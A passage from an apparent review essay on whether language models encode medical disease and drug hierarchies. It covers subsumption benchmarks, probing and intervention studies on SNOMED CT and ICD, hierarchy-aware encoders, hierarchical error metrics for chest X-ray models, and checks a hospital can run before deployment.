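A researcher should check each of these items against the current release of SNOMED CT before using it. For a true statement, the broader concept should be among the narrower one's ancestors, counting both stated and inferred links. For a false statement, the broader concept should not be among them, but terminologies are incomplete, so a missing link doesn't prove that the statement is false.

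In *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter check. They accept a pair as false only if no concept falls under both terms and declaring the terms mutually exclusive would not contradict the rest of the terminology. This would work for measles and rubella, but not for a reversed pair such as "pneumonia is a kind of viral pneumonia", because viral pneumonia falls under both terms. To show that a reversed pair is false, the researcher needs a counterexample, such as bacterial pneumonia.

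The three views lead us to expect different patterns of errors.

| View | True, no shared words | False, shared words | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear structure | mostly right, including for less familiar diseases | mostly right | mostly right |
| Word statistics | right if the two terms appear in similar texts | often wrong, because the diseases appear in similar texts | wrong more often if the broader term isn't clearly more general in its use |
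| Separate facts | right if people often state the link | right if people often warn about the confusion | inconsistent, and dependent on wording |

These are tendencies, because none of the views includes an exact account of how a model turns what it has stored into an answer. Under all three, a strong model could get the famous examples right. Medical websites often explain that German measles is not measles, so a model could have learned that sentence. The less familiar items are therefore more informative, and a real test would need hundreds of items of each kind, matched for how common the terms are.

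Adding synonyms to the test can help show whether shared words affect a model's answers. "German measles" and "rubella" name the same disease, but only "German measles" shares a word with "measles". If a model correctly says that rubella is not a kind of measles but says that German measles is, the shared word must have affected its answer. Similarly, "heart attack" shares a word with "heart disease", but its synonym "myocardial infarction" doesn't. Endocrinologists have proposed replacing the name "diabetes insipidus", partly because people confuse it with diabetes mellitus. Using one of the new names, "arginine vasopressin deficiency", would remove the shared word from the diabetes item too.

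### What models answer about diseases

Published tests cover parts of this design. The OntoLAMA benchmark (He et al.) includes a test on the Disease Ontology, a catalogue of about 11,000 human diseases. The model was given two short statements, one saying that something is a narrower disease and the other that it is a broader one, and had to fill in "yes" or "no" between them. Half of the pairs were true, and the false pairs were a mixture of random diseases and siblings.

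They tested RoBERTa-large (a 2019 relative of BERT) and a version of it trained on medical text. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on word2vec vectors. The table gives the accuracy after different amounts of training, averaged over several prompts. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training examples per answer | word2vec | RoBERTa-large | Medical RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not applicable | 59.8% | 49.7% |
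| 4 | 64.6% | 74.0% | 64.8% |
| 32 | not reported | 92.3% | 94.7% |
| 128 | 70.8% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

Without examples, both models did poorly, partly because the prompt was awkward. With 32 examples of each answer, 64 in total, they were right more than nine times out of ten. So few examples can't teach a model thousands of disease links, so the models must have already had most of the information they needed or been able to get it from the names.

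The high scores don't show that the models knew the direction of the links, because the rule that excludes pairs with a common narrower concept also excludes every reversed pair. The second disease in a random or sibling pair will usually be fairly specific, so a model could do well by answering "yes" whenever the second name sounds broad. Probes can use the same shortcut. Words shared by the two names would help the model further.

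The type of false pair strongly affects the scores of models that haven't been trained on a hierarchy. He, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* that an ordinary sentence encoder's F-score on the Disease Ontology fell from 0.389 with random false pairs to 0.235 when the false pairs were mostly siblings. Retraining the encoder on WordNet's hierarchy raised its score on the harder pairs to 0.566.

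TaxoGlimpse tested larger models in 2024. It covers ten taxonomies from eight fields. The 18 models answered questions of the form "Is X a type of Y?" with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". In the harder version, each question whose correct answer was "no" named a sibling of the true parent, such as "Is a dog a type of reptile?" The table shows GPT-4's results on this version.

| Taxonomy | Subject | Correct | "I don't know" |
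|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | shopping | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | shopping | 80.6% | 5.1% |
| Google | shopping | 85.7% | 1.1% |
| Schema.org | general | 73.4% | 19.3% |
| ACM-CCS | computer science | 70.8% | 1.7% |
| GeoNames | geography | 65.2% | 0.2% |
| Glottolog | languages | 62.6% | 15.4% |
| ICD-10-CM | diseases | 91.7% | 0.1% |
| OAE | adverse medical events | 82.2% | 3.5% |
| NCBI | living things | 65.3% | 13.2% |

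Accuracy generally fell from everyday subjects to specialist ones, but the two medical taxonomies were exceptions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included a lot about ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10, because insurers use it for billing. They attribute the good results on adverse events to the similar names of categories and their subcategories. Similar names could also have helped with ICD-10-CM. For example, S72 is "Fracture of femur", and the codes below it repeat most of that phrase.

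Accuracy on ICD-10-CM still declined from the broad chapters to the specific diseases. Sun and colleagues also tested whether models could recognize that the most specific entries belonged to each of the groups above them, a task they call instance typing. The models were more accurate at matching entries to their chapter than to their immediate parent. The entries were diseases with particular causes, not illnesses of individual patients, so for ICD-10-CM this was another test of is-a links, including indirect ones.

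The decline towards specific entries matters because a model can assign a disease to a chapter from its general subject, but needs to distinguish it from closely related diseases to place it in the right small group. The ICD result is still good evidence that models of that generation had learned many disease links, since the wrong answers in the harder version were plausible. The benchmark didn't include reversed links.

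More recent work also finds that related concepts are the hardest to tell apart. *Benchmarking Resource-Efficient LLMs for Research Topic Ontology Generation in the Biomedical Field* (2026) fine-tuned open models to label pairs of terms from MeSH, the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. The labels were "broader", "narrower", "same as" and "other". F1 scores ranged from 86.2% to 91.6%. Unrelated pairs were the easiest, and the best model on these got 194 out of 200 right. The hardest task was telling synonyms from is-a links. One model labelled 22 pairs of synonyms "broader" and 18 "narrower".

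Models have more difficulty finding the right place for a term among many candidates. In *Utilizing Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Medical Ontology Extension from Clinical Notes* (2025), a language model working alone placed new terms in a medical hierarchy with a precision of about 39%. Precision was 37% when the model worked down the hierarchy one level at a time, but 80% when the researchers combined that procedure with SapBERT, a smaller model trained to recognize medical synonyms. A language model may therefore be able to judge an individual link but not search a large hierarchy on its own. The Thai study also found that models often chose a neighbouring SNOMED CT concept that was too general or too specific.

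In *NeurOWL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding test from SNOMED CT and two other terminologies. They removed 5% of the logical statements from each terminology and tested their system on links that no longer followed from the rest. To create difficult false links, they replaced the correct broader concept with one no more than four steps away. The system reached an F1 score of up to 0.970. However, it combines a language model with a logical reasoner and a search for intermediate concepts, so the score doesn't measure how much of the hierarchy the language model itself represents.

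Tests of disease is-a links on the strongest current models are hard to find. These models would probably score much higher on TaxoGlimpse than GPT-4 did, but a higher score wouldn't show whether they had relied on the diseases' names, recalled the links or worked them out.

### Why recalling codes is different

A model can learn a medical category without learning the code that labels it. Most doctors know that viral pneumonia is a pneumonia, but many couldn't give its ICD-10 code, J12. Tests of codes are still useful because hospitals and insurers need exact codes.

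*Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications* (Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea, 2026) tested whether eight open models could give the code for an official description, and the description for a code, without looking anything up. The five classifications tested were ICD-10, ICD-11, a classification of disability, one of drugs, and the Gene Ontology.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the correct ICD-10 code for 4,007 of 12,542 descriptions, or 31.9%. For ICD-11, the newest version, it gave the correct code for 91 of 30,966, or 0.3%. Medical training didn't make up for smaller size, since MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, got 7.2% right on ICD-10. Asking the models to reason step by step made little consistent difference. We would expect this if the task depends on recall, because nobody can deduce that the code for viral pneumonia is J12.

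The performance gap between the two versions of the ICD shows why codes are a poor measure of medical knowledge. Both versions cover many of the same diseases, but ICD-11 uses new codes. The code for pneumonia, for example, changed from one beginning with J to CA40, so a model could represent the disease correctly and still get its new code wrong. Lunardi and colleagues attribute the failure on ICD-11 mainly to its recent introduction and its rarity in training text. ICD-11 also has more entries and finer distinctions, which may account for part of the drop.

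In TaxoGlimpse, Llama 3 70B correctly answered 88.1% of the harder yes/no questions about parent categories in ICD-10-CM. It is a close predecessor of the model that gave the right code 31.9% of the time. A yes/no answer is much easier to guess than a code, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But this result, too, shows that low accuracy on codes doesn't imply that a model knows equally little about how diseases are related.

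Llama 3.1 70B also often failed to give an ICD-10 code from its description, even when it could give the description from the code. It gave the exact official description for 2,131 codes. Given those descriptions, it failed to produce the correct code for 1,189 of them. Its 44% success rate was not much higher than the 31.9% it achieved on all descriptions. If the model had stored each code and description as a single two-way link, success in one direction should have made success in the other far more likely.

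Lunardi and colleagues suggest this is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". This fits the separate-facts view, at least for codes, but it is weak evidence about is-a links. A code and its description name the same category, so they should match in both directions, whereas an is-a link should hold in only one.

In 290 of 320 combinations of model, classification, prompt and task, the models' wrong answers were significantly closer to the right place in the classification than random answers would have been. For ICD-10, the average error was about three to five steps, out of a possible 14. This might suggest that the models contained rough information about where each disease belonged.

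When a task asks for codes, however, a model's wrong answers may be close to the right ones simply because ICD-10 codes that begin with the same characters are usually close together in the classification. A model that remembers the J and the 1 in J12 but gets the last digit wrong will usually still give a code in the block for influenza and pneumonia. The match between spelling and position is not perfect. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes ICD-10-CM's official blocks from groups of codes with the same first two characters. For example, J09, which covers some influenza, starts like J00, the code for the common cold, but belongs to the same block as J12. A fairer test would compare the model's wrong codes with random codes that start with the same characters.

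### Looking inside the models

Few studies have directly tested whether language models represent a medical hierarchy internally. Several studies have examined how models represent medical concepts, but most tested whether broad groups are separate, not whether one disease category falls under another.

*SMI* (2026) took vectors for ICD diagnoses from BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers, and clustered them automatically. The clusters matched the major ICD disease categories only weakly, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Vectors from the paper's own method, which uses the ICD hierarchy, scored 0.77. BioBERT's score shows that its vectors for diagnoses aren't arranged mainly by the major ICD categories. A small part of the vectors could still represent a hierarchy, because this kind of clustering uses all directions at once.

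We can group drugs by their mechanism, meaning how they act in the body, or by the medical specialty that uses them. Beta blockers, for example, share a mechanism, while "cardiology drugs" is a looser category of drugs that act in different ways but appear in the same clinics and texts. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) found that the internal vectors of five open models reflected both groupings, but in most of the models drugs clustered better by specialty than by mechanism.

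The word-statistics view predicts this, since drugs from one specialty tend to appear in similar texts. But the evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers measured clusters after compressing the vectors with a method that can distort distances. The specialties and mechanisms also divide the drugs differently, which can affect the scores. And the researchers didn't test whether the models represented narrower drug classes under broader ones.

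The largest study of disease categories inside models is *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, October 2026). It covered 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers took 8,617 hospital discharge notes, each with a main diagnosis code from ICD-9, and sorted the notes into 17 chapters. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguish the notes in one chapter from all the others.

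Single features were good at separating a chapter's notes from other notes. Given one note from a chapter and one from outside it, the best feature for that chapter ranked the chapter's note higher 80% to 92% of the time in the Qwen models and 70% to 90% in the Gemma models. Guessing would give 50%. A probe that used all of a layer's directions usually reached 90% to 93%.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested only the top categories of the ICD. They left out the lower levels because they doubted that the models' vectors could distinguish such fine categories, and because the detailed codes contain errors from billing and copied records. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model represents viral pneumonia as a kind of pneumonia, or pneumonia as a kind of lung disease. The experiments didn't require a hierarchy and could have been run with 17 unrelated labels.

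The features may also represent the subject of a note more than the category of a disease. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many became active on different kinds of text. All ten were active on full notes, by design, but only two to three were active in the Qwen models when the text was just the name of a disease, such as "acute myocardial infarction". The researchers see this as a strength, because it shows that the features respond to a patient's whole situation and not just to a disease name. However, it weakens the case that the features represent is-a links. Myocardial infarction is a heart disease whether or not anyone describes a patient who has it, so a feature for "heart disease" as a category in the taxonomy should respond to the name as well.

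A note about a heart patient mentions chest pain, heart tests and heart drugs, all of which could activate a feature for the general subject. The notes also included the section that gives the discharge diagnosis. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the chapters to hospital specialties. Their result could therefore come from a model that learned which words occur together in cardiology but did not learn any ordering of heart diseases.

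They also intervened on the models, which most medical studies don't do. They asked each model to choose the right chapter for a note from 17 lettered options, and added the direction for the correct chapter to its hidden state. In four of the five Qwen models, this raised the probability of the right letter by about 4 to 7 percentage points, from starting values between 38% and 58%. The fifth gave the same letter for most notes even without the intervention. In the Gemma models the effect was at most 2 points, and for two of them it wasn't clearly different from zero. In most models, random directions of the same size raised the probability much less or lowered it. With the intervention, three of the models also gave one or two more correct free-text diagnoses per hundred cases.

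The size of the intervention's effect didn't depend on how well the features separated the chapters. The features separated them about equally well in most layers, but in the Qwen models the intervention worked best in the second half of the network. Earlier studies outside medicine also found a gap between the information that can be read from a model's layers and the information the model uses.

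The list of chapters that the models saw also contains a mistake. It treats the sense organs as a separate chapter and leaves out injuries, so most of the code ranges are next to the wrong names. For example, it gives 460–519 for circulatory disease, but ICD-9 uses those numbers for respiratory disease. If the mistake affects only the prompt, it may have made the task harder for the models. If the researchers also used these ranges to sort the notes, many notes have the wrong chapter name. The features would still separate real groups of diseases, but the intervention would sometimes have pushed the models towards the wrong answer.

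Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, come closer to testing is-a links, although disease is only one of the dozens of classes they cover. They studied two Qwen3 models by copying part of the hidden state from one prompt into another. Their example uses the instance-of link between Amsterdam and "city". After they copy the right part of the hidden state from a prompt about Australia, the model should classify Amsterdam as a country instead of a city, but still name the Netherlands as the country Amsterdam belongs to.

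The second requirement makes this a strict test, because copying everything about Australia would change both answers. Zhang and colleagues found parts of the hidden state that changed the category and worked with new prompts, but the changes also affected some of the other information, and the results varied widely between classes. The category was therefore available to the model, but the methods couldn't fully isolate it.

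The same experiment would work for diseases. Researchers could copy the category from "rubella" into a prompt about Kawasaki disease. The model should then call Kawasaki disease a viral infection instead of a vasculitis, but still say it is named after a Japanese paediatrician. Neither name contains its category, so word matching couldn't produce the change. To test whether the model represents the levels of the hierarchy, they could copy the category from a disease that shares only a distant ancestor with Kawasaki disease in the hierarchy, and check whether only the answers below that ancestor change.

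## What the answers imply for reliability in specialist work

Even if that experiment succeeded, a hospital couldn't conclude that the model would classify its patients correctly. Probes and interventions don't measure how often a model's answers are consistent with the hierarchy. A user has to measure that on the task the model will do, because a model can have the right knowledge and still fail to apply it.

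*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) describes a gap between having medical knowledge and applying it. Six language models worked on problems about clinical trials and answered separate questions that checked whether they had the facts and rules each problem required. They averaged 0.918 accuracy on these questions but did poorly on the problems. The problems weren't about is-a links, but a model that passes a quiz on kinds of disease could fail in the same way when it processes a patient's record.

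### The right category with the wrong disease

A good result for broad categories is also weak evidence of a good result for narrow ones. *SMI* tested how often BioBERT's vector for an ICD category was closer to its true parent than to an unrelated concept. The rate was 85.1% at the broadest level and 58.6% at the finest, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance if each test compared the parent with one other concept. Among the finest categories, the rate was lower for rarer ones.

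Models that match images with text show a similar pattern. According to *Spectral Stratification of Semantic Abstraction in Vision-Language Models*, the main components of their vectors encode broad categories and later components add finer distinctions. Keeping only the main components made searches for narrow categories worse, while searches for broad ones still worked. Nava and Wyart's theory predicts the same order for word vectors. A model could therefore reliably recognize that a disease is a lung disease but often misidentify which one it is.

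Ordinary (flat) accuracy doesn't show this because it counts every wrong answer equally. In a small example tree, "disorder" branches into lung disease and injury. Lung disease branches into pneumonia and asthma, and pneumonia branches into viral and bacterial pneumonia. Injury includes fracture, which includes hip fracture. The table scores several answers for a patient with viral pneumonia.

| Answer | Flat accuracy | Steps from the truth | Overlap (F1) |
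|---|---|---|---|
| Viral pneumonia | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Asthma | 0 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Hip fracture | 0 | 6 | 0.00 |

To calculate the overlap, we add to both the correct answer and the model's answer all the categories above them except the top one. The correct answer, "viral pneumonia", becomes {viral pneumonia, pneumonia, lung disease}, and the answer "asthma" becomes {asthma, lung disease}. They share one category, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40. The answer "pneumonia" has perfect precision because it is true, and it loses points only because it is vague. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* proposes measures like these for free-text answers, so that "conifer" earns partial credit for a picture of a Norway spruce.

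### What distance says about harm

Distance measures how much of the classification an answer got right, not how much harm it would do. Viral and bacterial pneumonia are two steps apart whichever one is mistaken for the other, but the harm depends on which one the patient has. A patient with viral pneumonia who gets antibiotics takes a drug that doesn't work against the virus, while a patient with bacterial pneumonia who doesn't get them may become much sicker. "Hip fracture" is the most distant answer in the table, but a doctor would probably notice the mistake, so it might do less harm than a plausible one that nobody questions.

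Some dangerous errors can't be measured by counting steps between disease labels. *HalluCXR* (2026) found that five of six leading vision-language models, which process both images and text, described abnormalities in normal chest X-rays. A normal X-ray has no disease label to count from, yet an invented pneumothorax (air around the lung) could lead a doctor to insert a chest tube that the patient doesn't need.

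The distance between two diseases also depends on which classification tree is used. Viral pneumonia and measles are in different chapters of ICD-10, but they are much closer in a terminology that classifies both as viral infections. In *Abstraction Alignment* (2024), four medical experts examined a hospital dataset and found that its grouping of diseases didn't always match the World Health Organization's standards.

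The alternative is to have experts grade errors by their consequences, as in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). The experts called an error severe if it could compromise a diagnosis and minor if it left the clinical meaning largely unchanged. One training method reduced the share of image captions with severe errors from 82.5% to 50%, while the share with minor errors rose from 7.5% to 30%. Counting all errors equally would have shown a drop only from 90% to 80%. Expert grading is expensive, though, while a program can calculate distances for thousands of answers.

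### Catastrophic errors on chest X-rays

*Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies* (Schaper, Di Folco and colleagues, 2026) applied hierarchical scoring to five models that match chest X-rays with the names of findings. It used a Spanish dataset of 4,555 X-rays and a taxonomy of 117 categories. One score measures overlap, as in the table above, and another gives partial credit according to distance.

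The researchers also defined a Catastrophic Abstraction Error (CAE), which occurs when the findings a model names and the true findings share no category except the root. For example, calling a fracture a lung nodule is a CAE, but calling it osteopenia (low bone density) is not, because fractures and osteopenia are both skeletal abnormalities. The researchers added the top three categories themselves, and a different choice would change which errors count as catastrophic.

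A model gives each finding a score and reports those above a threshold. Schaper and colleagues first chose the threshold with the highest F1, then the one with the highest F1 among those that kept the CAE rate at or below 1% on validation data. The table gives the results on the test data, with F1 as a percentage.

| Model | F1, best threshold | CAE rate | F1, CAE limit | CAE rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
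| MedSigLIP | 22.4 | 19.5% | 17.9 | 0.9% |
| BiomedCLIP | 15.4 | 11.6% | 14.8 | 2.4% |
| MedCLIP | 14.0 | 0.2% | 14.0 | 0.7% |
| CLIP | 11.5 | 0.5% | 10.1 | 1.5% |
| PubMedCLIP | 9.7 | 1.5% | 10.1 | 2.2% |
| CLIP, trained on X-rays | 24.4 | 35.6% | 17.3 | 3.5% |
| CLIP, trained on X-rays and the taxonomy | 21.8 | 6.4% | 21.2 | 1.6% |

Before any further training, the two models with the best F1 made by far the most catastrophic errors (CAEs). Training CLIP on X-rays alone raised its F1 but made its CAE rate much worse. Anyone who chose a model by F1 would have picked the one with a CAE rate of 35.6%.

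The low rates can also mislead, because an X-ray can have several findings and a CAE requires the whole predicted set to miss the right branch. If the patient has a fracture, a model that reports only a nodule makes a CAE, but a model that lists every possible finding does not. The CAE limit works partly by making the model report more findings. Schaper and colleagues explain that a lower threshold makes a prediction from the right branch more likely. When they applied the limit to MedSigLIP, its overlap score fell from 43.2 to 31.7 and its distance score from 21.5 to 8.2. A radiologist would get fewer reports that miss the right branch entirely, but probably more false findings to rule out.

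Training on both X-rays and the taxonomy gave a better compromise, because the limit then barely lowered F1. The training pulled general concepts towards a central point and pushed specific ones away from it. Afterwards, the model's ordering of concepts from general to specific had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the taxonomy, up from 0.25. But PubMedCLIP already had a correlation of 0.72 despite having the lowest F1 of all, while MedSigLIP, which recognized findings better, had a correlation of −0.17. The order of the levels in a model's vectors is therefore not a reliable sign of how well the model recognizes findings.

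### Training an encoder on the hierarchy

Other remedies train a separate model on a terminology. In *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, He and colleagues retrained small sentence encoders, which turn a phrase into a single vector, to produce what they called Hierarchy Transformers. They placed the vectors in hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. This suits trees because the number of branches also grows rapidly with depth.

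The training has two goals. One is to bring each concept closer to its parent than to a wrong parent, and the other is to put the parent nearer the centre than the child. The retrained encoder then scores the claim that x is a kind of y by

s(x, y) = −[d(x, y) + λ(|y| − |x|)],

where d is the hyperbolic distance, |x| is the distance of x from the centre, and λ is a weight. In their example, "personal computer" is 19.1 from the centre, "computer" is 17.5, and the two are 5.9 apart. With λ = 1, "a personal computer is a computer" scores −4.3 and the reverse scores −7.5. The score therefore has a direction, which ordinary similarity lacks.

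The researchers tested this on SNOMED CT with ten false pairs for every true one. The table gives the F-scores for an encoder with 33 million parameters.

| Encoder | Random false pairs | Mostly sibling pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Not trained on the hierarchy | 0.297 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.888 | 0.743 |
| Hierarchy Transformer | 0.954 | 0.899 |

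The low scores in the second row show that a general similarity model is a poor judge of medical is-a links, but they don't show how a large language model would do. The high scores in the last row come from an encoder that had learned to extend a hierarchy it had mostly seen. Judging by the size of the dataset, about 87% of the true test pairs were indirect links, and many of these would follow from chains of direct links in the training data.

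The Hierarchy Transformer trained on SNOMED CT was also tested on the Disease Ontology, which was not in its training data. It scored 0.850 when the false pairs were random and 0.744 when they were siblings. Ordinary fine-tuning scored lower on the random pairs (0.684) but higher on the siblings (0.812), so the special geometry didn't always help with the harder distinction.

An encoder like this can check a proposed link between concepts or rank a concept's possible parents, but it doesn't change the chatbot that writes the answer. He and colleagues did not measure how much general language ability the encoder lost in retraining.

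### Finding a parent for a phrase that SNOMED CT lacks

Clinicians and patients often use phrases that aren't in the terminology. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* examined 54,986 real searches of the SNOMED CT browser and found that only 15.1% matched a term. For example, SNOMED CT has no concept for "cold-induced tingling in fingers", but it has the parent, "paresthesia of finger", and a broader ancestor, "paresthesia".

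The researchers used Hierarchy Transformers, and a later version, the Ontology Transformer, that also learns from logical definitions, to rank every SNOMED CT concept as a possible parent. They compared both models with SapBERT, the model trained on medical synonyms. The table shows how often the top five results included the exact parent, and how often they included either that parent or an ancestor up to four links above it.

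| Test set | Target | SapBERT | Hierarchy Transformer | Ontology Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hand-checked phrases | exact parent | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| | parent or ancestor | 20% | 33% | 29% |
| Findings, drugs and procedures | exact parent | 34% | 14% | 31% |
| | parent or ancestor | 36% | 70% | 63% |
| Diseases | exact parent | 49% | 15% | 40% |
| | parent or ancestor | 55% | 56% | 65% |

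The models trained on the hierarchy were much better at finding some correct ancestor, but no better than SapBERT at finding the exact parent. This is partly because the weight λ favours general concepts. A correct ancestor is a good starting point for a user who wants to browse, but it is less useful to a program that has to apply a rule for a specific disease.

The researchers write that a user would find a valid ancestor on the first page of results. This is plausible for the findings, drugs and procedures, where the average rank was 11 to 15, but on the hand-checked phrases it was 303 to 733. Those 100 phrases had a single annotator, and the disease set has only 55 queries, so small differences between the models mean little.

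Retrieval guarantees that every result is a real concept whose ancestors are already known, but the model still has to match the phrase to the right concept.

### Building the path into the vector

SMI takes the hierarchy from the classification and needs no further training. It represents a code by the sum of BioBERT's vectors for the names at five levels. For E11.2, the levels from top to bottom are endocrine disease, two categories of diabetes with complications, type 2 diabetes, and type 2 diabetes with kidney complications. The reasoning is that BioBERT's vectors are noisy for rare terms but more reliable for the broader, more common terms above them.

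This raised the F-score for finding links within the ICD from about 43 with BioBERT to 69. Part of that gain follows from the method itself, since a child's vector now contains its parent's. Predictions about patients are a fairer test. For 98 drugs that appeared only 10 to 20 times in the hospital data, the right drug was among the top 15 suggestions 44.2% of the time with a version that weights the levels, compared with 37.6% with BioBERT. For predicting deaths, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank patients by risk, rose only from 86.1 to 88.0.

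The method can't help to tell siblings apart. Type 2 diabetes with kidney complications and type 2 diabetes with eye complications share the first four levels, so those vectors cancel when we subtract one sum from the other:

v(kidney) − v(eye) = e(kidney) − e(eye),

where e is BioBERT's vector for the most specific name. Whatever BioBERT fails to distinguish at that level, SMI also fails to distinguish. *SMI* argues that its vectors separate any two codes better than BioBERT's do, but the proof assumes that adding shared ancestors leaves the relative difference in meaning unchanged, which isn't true of siblings.

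SMI also needs a correct code to start from and, like the ICD, allows each code only one parent. Someone has to map new diseases and local codes into the classification by hand.

### Repairing the terminology

All these remedies depend on an incomplete terminology. Training for Hierarchy Transformers treats any pair without a link in SNOMED CT as false, so the encoder can learn a mistake when a valid link is missing.

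Language models can help find missing links in a medical terminology. Researchers fine-tuned eight of them, four relatives of BERT and four generative models, to judge is-a links in the March 2023 US edition of SNOMED CT. They looked in places where two concepts have more than one closest shared descendant, which can be a sign that a link is missing. They kept only the 678 candidate links that all eight models accepted. A domain expert reviewed a random 100 of these and confirmed 93. If that rate holds for the rest, about 630 of the 678 are correct.

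Fine-tuning was important for this kind of work at the time. *Using Generative Large Language Models for Hierarchical Relationship Prediction in Medical Ontologies* (2024) found that without fine-tuning, only three of eight open generative models matched or outperformed fine-tuned BERT models.

The 93% doesn't measure how many missing links the eight models overlooked. *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* notes that the total number of missing links is unknown and that different methods find different subsets. Requiring all eight models to agree reduces false alarms but discards any real link that even one model rejects. The models may also share errors if they learned from the same examples. An expert still has to review each candidate, but reviewing 678 is far easier than searching all of SNOMED CT.

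### Checks before deployment

A hospital can test a model without access to its vectors, for example by asking about each link in the hierarchy in both directions, in separate conversations so that one answer can't influence the other.

| Is every A a B? | Is every B an A? | What the answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | A is a kind of B |
| no | yes | B is a kind of A |
| yes | yes | A and B are synonyms, or the model accepts anything related |
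| no | no | neither contains the other |

The test should include true synonyms, such as "taste dysfunction" and "taste disorders", a pair from *Benchmarking Resource-Efficient LLMs for Research Topic Ontology Generation in the Biomedical Field*. Otherwise a model could do well by never answering yes twice for the same pair. The test should also include siblings, and names that don't contain the name of their category.

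Serrano and colleagues found that open models often recognized true links in SNOMED CT but were worse at rejecting reversed ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped significantly. Aggarwal (2026) tested 17 models on 1,000 pairs of engineering topics, asking about each pair in both orders and combining the answers. Two consistent answers can still both be wrong, so a hospital should check them against its terminology.

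A second check is whether the model applies a rule for a class to its members. In *SylloBio-NLI*, Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues generated arguments of 28 logical forms from biomedical ontologies, and a hospital could write simpler ones for its own work. The rule should be invented, as in the earlier tests with made-up properties. For example, the prompt could state that a second pharmacist must sign every order for an NSAID, a class of anti-inflammatory painkillers.

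| Order | Is a second signature required? | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Naproxen | yes | the model doesn't apply the rule even to a familiar member |
| Etodolac | yes | the link is missing or unused for a less familiar member |
| Paracetamol | no | the model extends the rule to any common painkiller |

If the model gets etodolac wrong, the next step is to ask it directly whether etodolac is an NSAID. A wrong answer means the model lacks the link, and adding a list of NSAIDs to the prompt may solve the problem. If the answer is right, the model had the link but didn't use it, so a list may not be enough. It would be safer to have the model identify only the drug and have an ordinary program look up its class and apply the rule.

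The same test works for diseases. A rule about viral infections should apply to rubella but not to scarlet fever, which also causes a rash but is bacterial. The hospital should also check that the model doesn't extend a rule for naproxen alone to every NSAID.

The format of a question can also affect whether a model declines to answer it. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B declined to answer 15.1% of the harder yes/no questions on average, but only 0.5% of the multiple-choice ones. A model filling in a form that lists only specific diseases may therefore choose one even when it has little basis for doing so. Testers can include records that say "pneumonia" without giving a cause, and check whether the model answers "pneumonia, cause unknown" when the form allows it.

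Evaluations should report results for specific diseases separately from those for broad categories, along with the number of cases at each level. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 1%. A perfect result on 30 cases of a rare group of diseases is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.
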